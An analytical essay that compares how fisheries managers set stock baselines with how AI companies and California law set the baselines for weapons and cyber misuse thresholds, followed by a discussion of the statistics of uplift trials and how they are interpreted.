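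But the same data have another possible explanation. At 18 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, a curve with a steepness of 0.75 predicts about 7.2 million recruits, and the assessment found 3.6 million. A curve with a steepness of 0.39 predicts 3.6 million without any change in the environment. On this reading, the stock is worse at replacing itself when there are few parents, and fishing caused the whole decline.

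Penney and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Dynamic B<sub>0</sub> counts any persistent departure from the recruitment curve as a non-fishing effect, so the curve has to be right, which is hard to ensure because many assessments fix steepness in advance. The method also assumes that fishing has not changed growth or natural mortality. In practice, the effects of fishing and the environment are easier to separate than in the example, because a real record covers years when the stock was larger. If recruitment was already poor when there were plenty of parents, the environment is the more likely cause. If the stock and its recruitment declined together, the cause is much harder to identify.

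### Trying both baselines on real and simulated fish

Bessell-Browne and colleagues compared static and dynamic B<sub>0</sub> for Australian stocks in a 2022 paper, and Penney and colleagues summarise the results for five of them. After morwong, silver warehou shows the sharpest contrast between the two. In 2017 it was at 23 per cent of static B<sub>0</sub>, just above the limit, but close to its target relative to dynamic B<sub>0</sub>.

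The choice of baseline made little difference for some other stocks. Redfish had fallen to 3 per cent of static B<sub>0</sub> and looked about as depleted against dynamic B<sub>0</sub>, which fits the report's finding of substantial overfishing and little environmental effect. The two measures had been very similar for tiger flathead since 2001. But for blue grenadier, dynamic B<sub>0</sub> rose well above static B<sub>0</sub> after several unusually good years for young fish. A dynamic baseline can therefore make a rule stricter as well as more lenient, and the rule becomes steadily more lenient only when estimated productivity keeps falling.

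The Australian project used simulations to test what would happen if managers followed the dynamic rule, which a comparison of past assessments cannot show. Researchers created an artificial stock whose true size they knew, generated imperfect data from it, gave the data to an assessment model and applied a harvest rule to the result. They then removed the catch from the artificial stock and repeated the process over 50 simulated years. In some runs, natural mortality or unfished recruitment changed over time. The researchers simulated silver warehou, tiger flathead and eastern school whiting this way, and ran a separate simulation for a tropical prawn whose recruitment depends on the El Niño climate cycle. Some versions kept the limit fixed while the target moved.

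On average, the dynamic rule left fewer fish in the sea. It gave slightly larger and steadier catches and was less likely to recommend no catch. The gain in catch was small, partly because the two rules recommend the same fishing rate for a stock in good condition under both. Catches under the two rules also moved closer together over time, as the stock either recovered or settled at a lower level.

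More worryingly, the assessment model did not fully account for the changes in productivity for the three southeastern species, which biased its estimates. The bias was larger under the dynamic rules. The static rule kept the stock above the limit of 20 per cent of static B<sub>0</sub>, and happened to keep it at the target relative to dynamic B<sub>0</sub>. Under the dynamic rules, the stock fell below that limit and also missed the dynamic target, which those rules were designed to reach.

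Earlier studies of dynamic B<sub>0</sub> assumed that managers knew the stock's size and productivity perfectly, which would hide this problem. Penney and colleagues say the cause of the extra bias needs further work, so it may be fixable. Until it is fixed, the result is a strong argument against switching to a dynamic baseline merely because it is more realistic in principle.

When productivity changed in the simulations, successive assessments also revised their estimates of static B<sub>0</sub> to fit the new data. Even this static baseline may therefore move without managers deciding to rebase.

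### Eastern jackass morwong

Eastern jackass morwong was the first stock in Australia's southeastern trawl fishery for which scientists formally accepted a regime change. Since 2010, its assessments have assumed that productivity dropped in 1988, and they use a B<sub>0</sub> for later years that is 70 per cent below the original.

Measured against the original B<sub>0</sub>, the stock would have fallen below the limit in 2000 and reached 8 per cent by 2017. The new baseline is 30 per cent of the old one, so the same stock is at about 27 per cent of it, which is above the limit. A graph of the stock's status jumps in 1988 because the baseline changed, although the stock did not suddenly grow that year.

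There is a good scientific case for the revision. Estimated recruitment declined from 1969 to 2007. The fleet fished at about the target intensity between 1975 and 1995, so heavy fishing does not easily explain the early part of that decline. Penney and colleagues compared eight stocks in detail and used morwong as their example of strong environmental effects with little overfishing. They estimated that, without any fishing, the stock would have been at only 28 per cent of static B<sub>0</sub> in 2017.

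A sceptic can point out that fishing intensity was moderately above target from 1996 to 2014, when managers should have been especially careful with a less productive stock. Even relative to dynamic B<sub>0</sub>, the stock fell from its target level in 1988 to well below it in 2017. The evidence for environmental effects is also less varied than it looks, because all of the project's analyses depend on the same estimates of how far recruitment departed from the curve. An error in the curve could therefore undermine all of them.

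The project consulted managers, scientists, the industry and environmental groups, many of whom wanted irrefutable proof of an environmental cause before anyone relaxed a rule. Environmental groups and government departments were especially reluctant to blame anything but fishing. The researchers replied that so many factors affect the eggs, larvae and adults of these long-lived species that nobody is likely to identify a clear mechanism. They are probably right, so demanding such proof would in practice rule out rebasing.

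For morwong, the environmental explanation seems stronger. The single step in 1988 is harder to defend, because Penney and colleagues found that productivity had begun to fall about a decade earlier and kept falling afterwards. This is why they prefer dynamic B<sub>0</sub> to the current method. But a gradual baseline would still depend on the same recruitment estimates, and in simulations of other species it performed worse than a static one.

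### Northern cod

Catches of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador peaked at more than 800,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock later collapsed, and Canada closed the commercial fishery in July 1992, although it allowed small inshore catches in many later years. For more than a decade, Fisheries and Oceans Canada set the limit reference point at the average spawning biomass of the 1980s. Around 2020, its scientists estimated that the stock was at about half this limit, in what Canadian policy calls the critical zone.

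In 2023 the department extended its assessment model back to 1954 and adopted a much lower limit. This put the stock above the limit, in the cautious zone, although it had grown little for several years. In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes, up from about 13,000 tonnes under the previous year's restricted fishery.

A limit is supposed to depend on how well a small stock can replace itself, not on how large the stock once was. A longer record therefore doesn't have to raise the limit, even though Pauly's argument might suggest it would, since there were more cod in the 1950s and 1960s than in the 1980s. The longer record shows how many young fish the stock produced at a wider range of stock sizes, and it can reveal that a smaller stock still reproduces well. The 1980s average was also a rather arbitrary choice, because it described the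 stock after decades of heavy fishing and just before its collapse. On this reading, the department replaced a rough proxy with a better estimate.

On the less charitable reading, the department lowered a limit that the stock had been below for years, and the government raised the quota within a year. The department employs the scientists and manages the fishery, under a minister who faces pressure from coastal towns to reopen it. None of this shows that the new limit is wrong, because an honest revision could have led to the same events. A better test would be whether the department would have acted as quickly on a revision that raised the limit and required a smaller catch.

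The Australian and Canadian cases involve different kinds of rebasing. For morwong, scientists concluded that the sea had changed and lowered their estimate of what it could support. For northern cod, they used a longer history to reconsider how small the stock could safely become. In both cases the stock's official status improved though the number of fish had not increased, so anyone looking only at the status would have mistaken a change of baseline for a recovery.

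### Changing wrongly and failing to change

Managers who keep an outdated baseline may wait for a recovery that cannot happen. If a stock's unfished size has fallen to 28 per cent of the old B<sub>0</sub>, it will never reach a target of 48 per cent, even if all fishing stops. At that size, the Australian rule permits only about half the full fishing rate, and any fishing would bring the stock closer to the limit. Crews would lose income for no lasting gain in fish. However, most of the fish they did not catch would remain in the sea, and managers could raise the quota once they recognised the mistake.

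The opposite mistake can be much harder to notice. Suppose managers blame the environment for the invented stock's poor recruitment, when the true cause is a steepness of 0.39 instead of 0.75. They adopt dynamic B<sub>0</sub> and allow fishing at the full rate, which they calculated with the wrong steepness. The stock settles at about 22 per cent of its true unfished size. But the model treats the missing recruits as an environmental effect, so it estimates the stock at about 44 per cent of dynamic B<sub>0</sub>, which seems high enough to justify the full rate indefinitely. The stock never recovers under this fishing, and that seems to confirm the managers' belief that it could not recover.

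Stopping fishing would help to distinguish between the explanations. If the environment has halved recruitment, the invented stock will level off at about 9,100 tonnes, but if fishing caused the decline, it will eventually grow back towards 20,000. The static rule closes the fishery at 18 per cent, which automatically provides this test, while the dynamic rule lets fishing continue and so delays the evidence that could correct it. For a slow-growing species, though, the test might take decades, and a fishing town may not survive such a long closure.

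Penney and colleagues advise managers to move the baseline only when there is strong evidence of a clear and persistent environmental trend, and when they have ruled out faulty models and poor data as the cause. They also want managers to decide first on their goal for a stock that has become permanently less productive. Australia's 2018 policy did not address the absolute number of fish such a stock needs to keep reproducing. If the environment alone can push the stock to a very low level, a limit set at a fixed percentage of a falling baseline may protect very few fish.

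They recommend that the main Australian assessments routinely report a stock's status against both static and dynamic B<sub>0</sub>. If this had been done for silver warehou in 2017, managers would have seen before choosing a catch that the stock was near its target by one measure and near its limit by the other.

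## The baselines written into AI frameworks and laws

AI companies also have to choose a baseline when they write a threshold for misuse, and they have chosen differently.

The companies' frameworks start from much the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Typically, a model crosses the biological threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. But "available" could mean available today or before chatbots, and the resources may or may not include other AI models. The table sorts the thresholds for chemical, biological and cyber misuse by how the companies settle these questions.

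| Kind of baseline | Company and version | Threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegged | OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| Pegged | Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacing rare experts in making novel chemical or biological weapons | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example |
| Counterfactual | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift | A baseline without generative AI |
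| Moving | Amazon, February 2025 | Uplift for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Other public research or existing tools |
| Moving | Microsoft, February 2025 | All the dangerous capabilities it tracks | Current tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Moving | Meta, February 2025 | Enabling a catastrophic scenario | The same world without this one model |
| Moving | OpenAI, May 2026 | Lowest tier for weapons | Public information or search engines |
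| None stated | Anthropic, July 2026 | Helping people with basic training make non-novel weapons | |
| Absolute, or nearly so | OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Novel biological threats; the two highest cyber levels | |

### The tools of 2021

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, models released since then cannot raise it.

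OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody can currently bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available as of 2021 as an example of existing ones. This suggests that the company wanted a baseline without advanced AI, though a 2021 baseline would still include some AI, because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, that year.

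That test combines two baselines. One is today's tools without frontier AI, a counterfactual baseline that rises if laboratory equipment becomes cheaper or easier to use. The other is the tools of 2021, a pegged baseline that stays fixed. The test gives almost the same result with either baseline as long as ordinary tools improve slowly.

OpenAI's Critical level for biology has no baseline. A model reaches it by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by using laboratory equipment to carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. The Critical level for cyberattacks also has no baseline. A model with the right tools reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human guidance, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction.

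This cyber threshold has already been useful as a trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model was the first to meet it. The definition did not require OpenAI to subtract what rival models could already do.

Even so, the definition can shift a little, because the targets have to be "hardened". If defenders use AI to repair their software, a model will need more skill to meet the definition in 2028 than it needed in 2026. That seems reasonable, since better defences offset the extra skill. The High level for cyberattacks can shift more. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and once one company has released a model that removes a bottleneck, another could argue that its own model removes no existing one. OpenAI limits this risk by naming specific abilities that count, such as automating a whole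 attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), written to meet Californian and European requirements, keeps the 2021 baseline for the middle of its three tiers of weapons risk. The lowest tier is for models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but it sets no date for that comparison. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above their results, so a model can fit both tiers if it is hardly better than a search engine of 2026 but far better than anything from 2021. The sensible course is to put such a model in the higher tier.

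OpenAI has also been working on a replacement for the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version when it classed Astra as Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave a specialised hacking model the same rating in November. The continued use of that rating is only weak evidence that the 2021 wording survives, because a rewritten framework could keep the names of the levels and change the biological baseline.

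OpenAI's newest idea would avoid using existing tools as a baseline. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay in which OpenAI proposes shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A fixed perplexity score would be an absolute threshold, unaffected by rival models. But perplexity measures general ability, so it cannot show on its own whether a model helps people make weapons. The essay also proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which OpenAI would let change as its confidence in safety techniques grows.

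### Anthropic's baseline from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's baseline for weapons changed over the nine versions of its policy that it published between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first version, the company used a counterfactual baseline, comparing its models with sources that did not involve AI, such as search engines and textbooks.

The October 2024 version used a pegged baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised knowledge at the start. The phrase left it unclear whether those resources included AI, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and anyone with a subscription could use it online.

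Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes that doubt for one threshold but gives another no baseline. The first concerns novel chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. An assessor imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place from the design of the weapon to its release.

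In a footnote to the word "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023. So the assessor has to ask whether the team would need the specialist if it had only the AI of 2023, and then whether it still needs the specialist with the new model.

This baseline is slightly more permissive on paper than the one from 2023, because it assumes that attackers already have some AI, but the difference may be small in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in biology. If this assessment of its own products was right, and the same was true of other companies' models, the AI of 2023 would have added little to what a weapon maker could do.

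The main text of the threshold is less firmly tied to 2023 because it refers to human expertise that is "currently" the primary barrier to making novel weapons. If another developer released an open-weight model in 2027 that supplied this expertise to everyone, the expertise would no longer be the main barrier, and someone could argue that the next model replaces nothing scarce. The footnote supports the opposite conclusion, but it begins with "e.g.", which makes it weak support for a rule about pandemics.

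A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't say what baseline it measures that help against. An assessor could choose search engines, the tools of 2023 or the chatbots of 2026, and each choice could lead to a different result.

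The omission matters less because Anthropic already has protections against this danger, including filters that block dangerous requests, stricter access rules and security against theft, and plans to maintain or improve them. But Anthropic also recommends that, at this threshold, all developers in the industry make a strong argument that using their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This moves the baseline question from the trigger to the response, because the recommendation does not specify which date or which other tools to compare against.

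Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

### Everything already on the market

For both weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon measures whether a model gives material uplift beyond other public research or existing tools. It gives internet search as its example of an existing tool. Williams and colleagues point out that "existing tools" might also include other AI models, and in ordinary English the phrase does cover a rival company's chatbot.

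Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models in its baseline, but this comparison isn't in the definitions of its levels, so it is easy to miss. The definitions grade a model's help by the training of the person receiving it. For example, a model reaches the High level if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science education, or with a novel weapon to an expert. Microsoft considers current tools later, when its assessors weigh the test results against other evidence to decide which level a model has reached.

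Meta's wording is potentially the most permissive. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies finished equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either one, so under a literal reading neither would reach Meta's critical threshold. If only one company had finished, its model would have reached it. The rule would therefore be weakest when dangerous models were common. Meta may apply it more cautiously than that, and Williams and colleagues find it unclear how the company uses the definition in practice.

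Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a baseline to its threshold. The February 2025 version covered significant assistance to an attacker with few resources and included no baseline. The September 2025 version refers to a baseline without generative AI, which excludes rival chatbots from the comparison, although the company may still consider other public models when it decides how closely to guard its own.

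An invented example illustrates the practical effect of these differences. Testers ask novices to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon, and 34 per cent succeed with an AI model's help. Each company requires safeguards if that rate is at least 10 percentage points higher than the rate with the baseline tools.

| Baseline tools | Success without the new model | Added by the new model | Safeguards required? |
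|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 29 points | Yes |
| Today's tools without AI | 8% | 26 points | Yes |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 22 points | Yes |
| Everything available today | 30% | 4 points | No |

A company's choice among the first three baselines makes no difference for a model this strong, but it would for a weaker model with which 17 per cent of novices succeed. That model would require safeguards if measured against the tools of 2021, to which it adds 12 points, but not against today's tools without AI (9 points) or the AI of 2023 (5 points). The exact year therefore matters most when models first approach the threshold. Later, it matters more whether the baseline includes recent AI.

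The Frontier Model Forum uses this problem as its argument for a baseline year. As ordinary resources improve, the apparent effect of each new model might stay the same or shrink, while the models become more dangerous. The forum calls this a "shifting goalpost". It also warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible in the long run, and it leaves the choice of baseline open.

### What the law treats as public already

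California's Senate Bill 53 also has a baseline in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes the risk from information a model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model).

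The exclusion's wording removes every foundation model from the comparison, so the baseline is a counterfactual one, today's public information without the AI models. If the exclusion had covered sources "other than this model", a developer could have pointed to a rival's chatbot and said that the dangerous information was already public.

AI output could still enter this baseline indirectly. If someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions and posts the answer on a website, a developer might argue that the website is the source. A court might disagree, but the law would be stronger if it addressed this directly. Fishing can similarly affect B<sub>0</sub> through recent measurements of growth.

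The exclusion is also narrower than the companies' baselines because it covers only information. A textbook may describe a laboratory method as fully as a chatbot does, but only the chatbot can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. To rely on the exclusion for that advice, a developer would have to show that the public could find something substantially similar elsewhere.

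California's law lets developers choose their own capability thresholds, so OpenAI can use a 2021 baseline in its Californian framework and another company can use a moving one. New York's lawmakers revised their RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow the Californian law closely, so it probably treats public information the same way.

### The fisheries counterparts

Each of these baselines has a rough equivalent in fisheries, but fisheries managers worry about a stock that is too small, while AI companies worry about a capability that is too great. A fisheries rule therefore becomes more permissive when its baseline falls, whereas an AI rule becomes more permissive when its baseline rises.

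| AI baseline | Fisheries counterpart | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | Static B<sub>0</sub> | A decision to rebase, or a better estimate |
| The best AI models of 2023 | Catch rates from 1986 to 1995 | The same, but earlier AI or fishing is already included |
| Today's tools without AI | Dynamic B<sub>0</sub> | Changes unrelated to AI or fishing |
| Whatever is available now | The average stock over the past five years | AI releases or fishing |

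The most important similarity between a baseline pegged to a year and static B<sub>0</sub> is that the regulated parties cannot move either one. A fleet cannot lower static B<sub>0</sub> by catching more fish, and a company cannot improve the tools of 2021 by releasing another model. Both baselines can still become outdated when the world changes for other reasons. Static B<sub>0</sub> is harder to determine. Researchers could study what people did with the tools of 2021 at the time, but nobody may ever have seen a stock at static B<sub>0</sub>, which is why assessments keep revising it.

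The 2023 AI baseline is more like Australia's reference period of 1986 to 1995, which may have started after decades of fishing, because developers had been building large language models for years before 2023. Later activity cannot move either baseline, but earlier activity had already affected the level at which each was set. The resulting error can be large for fish, but the AI of 2023 had probably not changed very much for weapons.

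A baseline of today's tools without AI corresponds to dynamic B<sub>0</sub>. Both are meant to exclude the regulated activity but include changes with other causes. Dynamic B<sub>0</sub> allows for a warmer sea that suits the fish less well, and the AI baseline allows for cheaper DNA synthesis or a new textbook. In principle, this makes them fairer than a fixed value, but both depend on someone correctly separating the effects of the regulated activity from those of everything else.

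A rule that compares each new model with whatever is available now most closely resembles the fisheries rule that compares a stock with its own recent average, which heavy fishing lowers. Each AI release improves the tools that developers will compare the next one against. The AI baseline may shift even faster, because a five-year average responds slowly, while a comparison with current tools changes on the day of a release.

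### Where the comparison breaks down

Fisheries managers usually set one catch limit for a stock and divide it among the boats. Each AI company, by contrast, writes its own framework and applies it to its own models. A fishery run this way would let each skipper fish as long as his own catch made little difference to the stock, given what the other boats were taking. Even with an accurate B<sub>0</sub>, nobody would be checking the total catch. A shared baseline for AI would make the companies' decisions easier to compare, but it would not limit their combined effect.

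The fisheries rules also define the margin much more precisely. Australian managers stop targeted fishing below 20 per cent of B<sub>0</sub>, and anyone can check the arithmetic. AI companies require uplift that is "meaningful", "material" or "significant", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer must interpret these words. A company could keep the tools of 2021 as its baseline and still loosen the rule by gradually requiring more uplift before calling it meaningful. In this respect, a pegged baseline gives less protection in AI than static B<sub>0</sub> gives in a fishery.

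Another difference is that fish stocks can recover by breeding. If managers find they have allowed too much fishing, they can close the fishery, and the stock will often recover, although some Australian stocks have not. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, or add filters to it, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. A recent average of fish stocks can rise again after a few good years, but the best open-weight model available to an attacker will hardly ever get worse. A moving baseline that includes such models therefore has almost no way to become strict again.

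The same fact is also the best argument for a moving baseline. Once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, safeguards on a similar model may prevent few attacks, but a threshold pegged to 2021 will still require those safeguards. Fisheries managers seldom face this problem so starkly, because catching fewer fish normally leaves more in the sea.

The most basic difference is that fisheries scientists have a population model and AI companies have nothing like it. Scientists can rerun a simulation of a fish stock without fishing, but nobody has an equation for how easily a novice could make a weapon today if AI had never been invented. There is also no simple way to remove AI's influence from today's tools, because scientists write papers and software with its help.

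This gap will be hard to fill with better data. Fishery managers learn about a stock partly from the record of past overfishing. The equivalent record for AI would be a long list of attempted attacks, showing which tools each attacker used and whether the attack succeeded. There have been too few biological attacks for such a list to be useful, so companies have to find the baseline by experiment.

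## How the control group in an uplift trial sets the baseline

An uplift trial is the usual safe approximation of the ideal experiment, in which novices would try to make a real weapon. Researchers start by recruiting people who resemble the attackers they worry about. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. For three of the four kinds of weapon, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject.

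The researchers then divide the participants at random into two groups. Both groups attempt the same tasks with the baseline tools, and one group also gets the model. Graders who don't know which participants had the model score the results, and the researchers compare the two groups' averages. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups about equally able and motivated, so a large gap between their averages probably comes from the model.

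Uplift trials are expensive and rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits the trial OpenAI ran with GPT-4 more than a year earlier.

The control group's result is the baseline, so the baseline depends on what else the researchers let that group use. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of problems to solve at a computer. Participants with AI models did better than the controls on seven of them. For the eighth, the researchers had given everyone a published paper that described the key method, and the controls scored 58 per cent against 53 per cent for the group with the models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the advantage because nobody had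 to find the method. Some models also refused to help with this task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the paper may not be the whole explanation.

### The difference and the ratio

Let p<sub>0</sub> be the control group's success rate and p<sub>1</sub> the success rate of the group with the model. There are two common ways to summarise the uplift:

- difference = p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>
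- ratio = p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>0</sub>

If 10 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the treatment group succeed, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 4.

The success rate p<sub>1</sub> cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/p<sub>0</sub> and the difference cannot exceed 1 − p<sub>0</sub>. The same limits apply to average scores on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent.

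| Control group's success rate | Highest possible ratio | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 95 points |
| 25% | 4 | 75 points |
| 50% | 2 | 50 points |
| 80% | 1.25 | 20 points |

A rule that requires a ratio of 5 cannot fire once more than 20 per cent of the controls succeed, even if every novice with the model succeeds. Better baseline tools therefore lower the highest possible ratio as well as the measured uplift. A rule that requires a difference of 10 percentage points has the same problem, but only once more than 90 per cent of the controls succeed.

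Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nevertheless recommend the ratio as the main measure. It is easy to understand, and it has no units, so in principle one can compare a trial that measures accuracy with one that measures speed. If no control succeeds but somebody with the model does, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the model has created a new capability. That makes sense if the task is impossible without the model, but in a small trial the controls may all have failed by chance. If their true success rate is 10 per cent, a group of ten will have no successes about 35 per cent of the time.

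The difference between the two groups' success rates is a better guide to the harm a model adds than their ratio, so Koessler and colleagues' preference for extra deaths over percentages applies here too. If a model raises the success rate of 100 attackers from 50 to 75 per cent, there are 25 more successful attacks, but the ratio is only 1.5. If it raises the rate from 1 to 5 per cent, there are only four more, but the ratio is 5. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this logic to propose thresholds based on expected harm. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the result without AI from the result with it. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

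Some papers report a third summary, the odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the ordinary ratio. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 25 per cent chance means odds of one to three. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5 per cent among controls and just over 17 per cent among novices with the models, an ordinary ratio of roughly three and a half. The two measures are close when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. For example, an increase from 25 to 99 per cent gives a ratio just below 4 and an odds ratio of 297.

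### Trials on paper

The largest early trial was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It tested GPT-4, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of making and releasing a biological weapon. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students.

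OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. It had set a stricter standard than usual because it was testing many differences at once, and noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that adjustment. Vaccaro and colleagues argue against relying on such strict adjustments in safety research, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Another weakness of the student result is that the students had the ordinary version of GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals, while the biologists used a version that answered dangerous questions directly.

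Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, describes a trial with groups of eight to ten people. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's, which gave ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

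Anthropic had said it would consider the risk acceptable if the ratio was 2.8 or below, and would expect significant additional risk if it was 5 or above. But with the controls at 25 per cent, even a model that produced perfect plans would have reached only 4. Anthropic offered a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the upper threshold. If this means the difference between the two averages, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A score of 70 per cent would have reached the lower threshold. If the controls had averaged 36 per cent, though, even a perfect score would have counted as acceptable.

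The ratio also depends heavily on the score of a very small control group. Anthropic gives that score as 25 per cent, plus or minus 13 percentage points. If Opus 4's score stayed at 63 per cent, a control score of 12 per cent would give a ratio of 5.3, above the upper bar, and a control score of 38 per cent would give 1.7, well below the lower bar.

Although 2.53 was in the acceptable range, Anthropic thought it was too close to the bar to rule out danger, so it released Opus 4 with stronger protections than its rules required. This was a judgement, and a company in more of a hurry could have used the same numbers to justify releasing the model without those protections.

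A score of 63 per cent is a share of the marks on a grading scheme, not a chance of success. Every participant made at least one critical error, so as far as the graders could tell, none of the plans would have worked as written. The ratio compares these marks, and nobody knows how a given increase in marks changes the chance of a real attack.

Gupta and colleagues used the difference instead. In their trial, a model gives material uplift if it improves a score by at least 10 per cent of the scale's range and the improvement is statistically significant. The model has to meet this standard both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. Only the radiological plans met it. Amazon then added safeguards and repeated the tests, and it reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

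The comparison of revised plans lacks a proper control group, because nobody revised a plan without the model. The same people wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work. This probably did not create a false alarm, because the rule also required the model to help people starting from scratch.

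### A trial in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the hands-on work. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic describes a small laboratory trial from 2024 in which eight people attempted basic procedures. The trial found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the control group, which had only the internet. A model cannot add much when the control group is already succeeding.

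Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, without teaching them how. All of them had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers divided them into groups, so the course could not explain a difference between the groups.

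The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 controls did, compared with four of the 77 people who had the models. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

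There were some signs that the AI models helped. At almost every intermediate step, more people with the models succeeded than controls. In the group with the models, 69 per cent kept a cell culture growing, compared with 55 per cent of the controls. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not show that those models gave no uplift.

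| Models and task | Controls | With models | Difference | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, written plan | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, written plan | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 | 4 |
| Mid-2025 models, three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 | 15 |
| Mid-2025 models, cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.2 | 1.8 |

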